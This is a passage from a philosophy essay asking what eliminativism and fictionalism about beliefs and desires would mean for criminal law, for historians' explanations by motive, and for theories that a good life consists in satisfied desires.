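Most verdicts can survive Posłajko's view, since it can be true that the man thought the umbrella was his. But Posłajko also suggests that people should stop using beliefs to explain what caused an action and ask instead, "In light of what reasons are their actions justified?" That question isn't quite enough for a court. In an English case of 1850, a constable called Dadson shot a man running away with stolen wood. Constables could lawfully shoot an escaping felon, and the man was a felon because of his earlier convictions, but Dadson didn't know about them. The man's being a felon would have justified the shooting, but it wasn't Dadson's reason, and the judges upheld his conviction. A court therefore has to ask which considerations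 the defendant was aware of. It may also have to ask which of them led him to act, and that looks like a question about causes.

A fictionalist has to explain why a man should go to prison for something that is true only in a story. The best answer is probably that real facts about him make it true in the story, just as the number of bicycles determines how many horses there are in a game where bicycles count as horses. But then those facts justify the punishment, and the court needs to know what they are.

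The other senses of "illusion" would change the law much less. Lawyers already distinguish between intending a death and recklessly risking one, whether or not psychologists find that distinction useful. Courts also don't rely only on what defendants say about their motives, since guilty people have reasons to lie.

### Motives in history

In his 2018 book, Rosenberg argues against narrative history, which explains events by what people thought and wanted. He thinks no brain state has content, so no such explanation is true. Historians disagree, for example, about why Hitler declared war on the United States in December 1941, when his treaty with Japan didn't require it. On Rosenberg's view they are all mistaken, because Hitler had no reasons for doing so.

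Defenders of history can rightly answer that much of it isn't about motives. Historians count deaths and trace the prices of grain. The philosopher Arthur Danto also pointed out that historians often describe an event by what came after it. Nobody in 1618 could have known that the Thirty Years War had begun, so a historian who says that it began then isn't reporting anyone's thoughts. But explanations that don't mention motives can still assume them. Wages in England rose after the Black Death because there were fewer workers, and this explanation assumes that landlords wanted their fields worked and that labourers preferred higher pay.

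A better reply is that evidence can count for or against a claim about motives. If Hitler declared war because he thought that war with America was coming anyway, we would expect to find that he had told his officers so beforehand. If he mainly wanted to encourage Japan, we would expect different evidence in the diplomatic records. Rosenberg complains that stories about motives predict very little. Few of them predict the next war, but they can predict what a historian will find in an archive, and those findings may show that a favourite explanation was wrong. Rosenberg would have to explain such successful predictions without saying that the documents have content.

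A historian who accepted fictionalism could go on looking for evidence about what Hitler believed, but might have to accept that some disputes about it have no answer. Where a realist thinks the answer exists but has been lost, a fictionalist may say that the story doesn't settle the question. Dennett might agree with the fictionalist in some cases, since he thinks two interpretations of a person can fit equally well.

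Evidence that people misreport their motives affects how historians should work. People in the choice blindness experiment defended choices they had never made, so a general may sincerely misremember why he attacked. Letters and minutes from before the battle are usually better evidence of his reasons than his memoirs.

### Satisfied desires

Many philosophers and economists think it is good for people to get what they want. If there are no desires, satisfying them can't be what makes anyone's life go well. An eliminativist could say instead that pleasure is good and pain is bad, since the arguments against beliefs and desires are mostly about content, and Parent's version of eliminativism leaves open whether there are feelings. Someone who rejected feelings too would find it much harder to say what makes a life go well.

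Fictionalism is harder to accept here than in ordinary conversation. According to folklore, Santa Claus wants children to be good, but nobody benefits him by behaving well. If the woman wants bread only according to folk psychology, it isn't obvious why giving her some would benefit her. The fictionalist can say that bread relieves her hunger, which is real. Her wish that her daughter will pass an exam is harder to account for in this way, especially if the woman is too ill to hear the result.

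Posłajko writes about beliefs, but one could extend his view to desires. The woman would then truly want bread, and that would be enough to make it good for her to have some. A thing can matter to someone without belonging to a natural kind. Meals probably don't form a natural kind either, but people need them.

Research on wanting and liking suggests that seeing a picture of a cigarette can make a smoker crave one he won't enjoy. Hardly anyone thinks that satisfying this craving is good for him in the way that it is good for a woman when her daughter passes a test. So even if desires are fully real, anyone who thinks that satisfying them makes a life better has to say which desires count. People's own reports can help. In the study of choices between homes, people described fairly accurately how much weight they had given to size or traffic noise, and their reports show what they value in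 a home. But a smoker may report his craving just as accurately, so an accurate report isn't enough to show that a desire counts.
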